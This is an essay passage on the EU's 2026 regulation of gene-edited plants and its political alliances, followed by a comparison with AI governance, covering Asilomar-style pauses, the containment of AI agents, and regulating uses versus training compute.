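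The EU adopted a new regulation on June 17, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding are exempt from the existing rules for genetically modified organisms once officials verify their status. Those with larger or more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorization, and member states may ban their cultivation. The European Commission says the regulation will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing rules.

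Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the EU reform as a shift toward judging plants by their final genetics. The shift is incomplete, because the regulation still defines its scope by technique, bags of edited seed must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use either category of plant. Parliament also insisted on excluding plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides from the category with lighter rules, which keeps out the best-known traits of the 1990s. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the reform offers no similar route for animals or microorganisms.

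The alliances changed more than the arguments did. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called the reform a "landmark decision". Supporters talked about competitiveness, drought and using fewer pesticides. Opponents in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complained that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, much as their predecessors had in the 1990s. Legislators took some of these concerns seriously, and The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists safeguards against market concentration and a right for farmers to save and replant seed.

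The European framing has lasted in law for more than thirty years, but this does not prove that most Europeans still accept it, because EU laws are hard to replace. The Commission, Parliament and most governments must agree. The reform came eight years after the court's ruling, even though the farm lobby supported it.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have drawn on Asilomar's reputation and met at the same site. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there that produced 23 principles for AI, which the institute cited in its 2023 pause letter. Grace wrote a case study of the 1975 meeting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. She considers factors such as the size of the field, commercial involvement and the threat of lawsuits and legislation. In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth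 anniversary. Their agenda was much wider than in 1975 and included biological weapons and the combination of AI with biotechnology.

AI is a harder case on all three of Grace's factors. The biologists were a small group who depended on public grants, and they paused a few types of experiment for several months. AI companies fund themselves and would have to pause their main business. South Seattle Emerald doubts that even biologists could repeat Asilomar, because so many of them now have money at stake.

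Containment is also harder for AI. Biologists can learn a great deal from bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but companies earn money from AI agents by connecting them to customers' computers. Biologists could test their main fear fairly quickly by studying one laboratory strain, and the results were reassuring, but no test of a current AI model could offer the same reassurance about a more capable one.

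The distinction between product and process also has a rough counterpart in AI policy. People who see AI as a normal technology prefer to regulate uses such as hiring or medicine, which resembles the American approach to crops. Regulating models by the computing power used to train them resembles the European approach. But the two sides have partly swapped approaches, since the EU's AI Act began with uses, while the frontier AI laws of California and New York focus on models. A permanent European preference for regulating processes therefore explains little about AI policy.

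The comparison also fails because officials can examine a modified maize plant's few new traits before farmers sow it, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI model after its release. The technique used to modify a plant is a poor guide to its danger, because breeders can sometimes produce the same mutation in other ways. Training compute is at least a rough guide to what a model can do, so the usual objection to regulating the process is weaker for AI than for crops.
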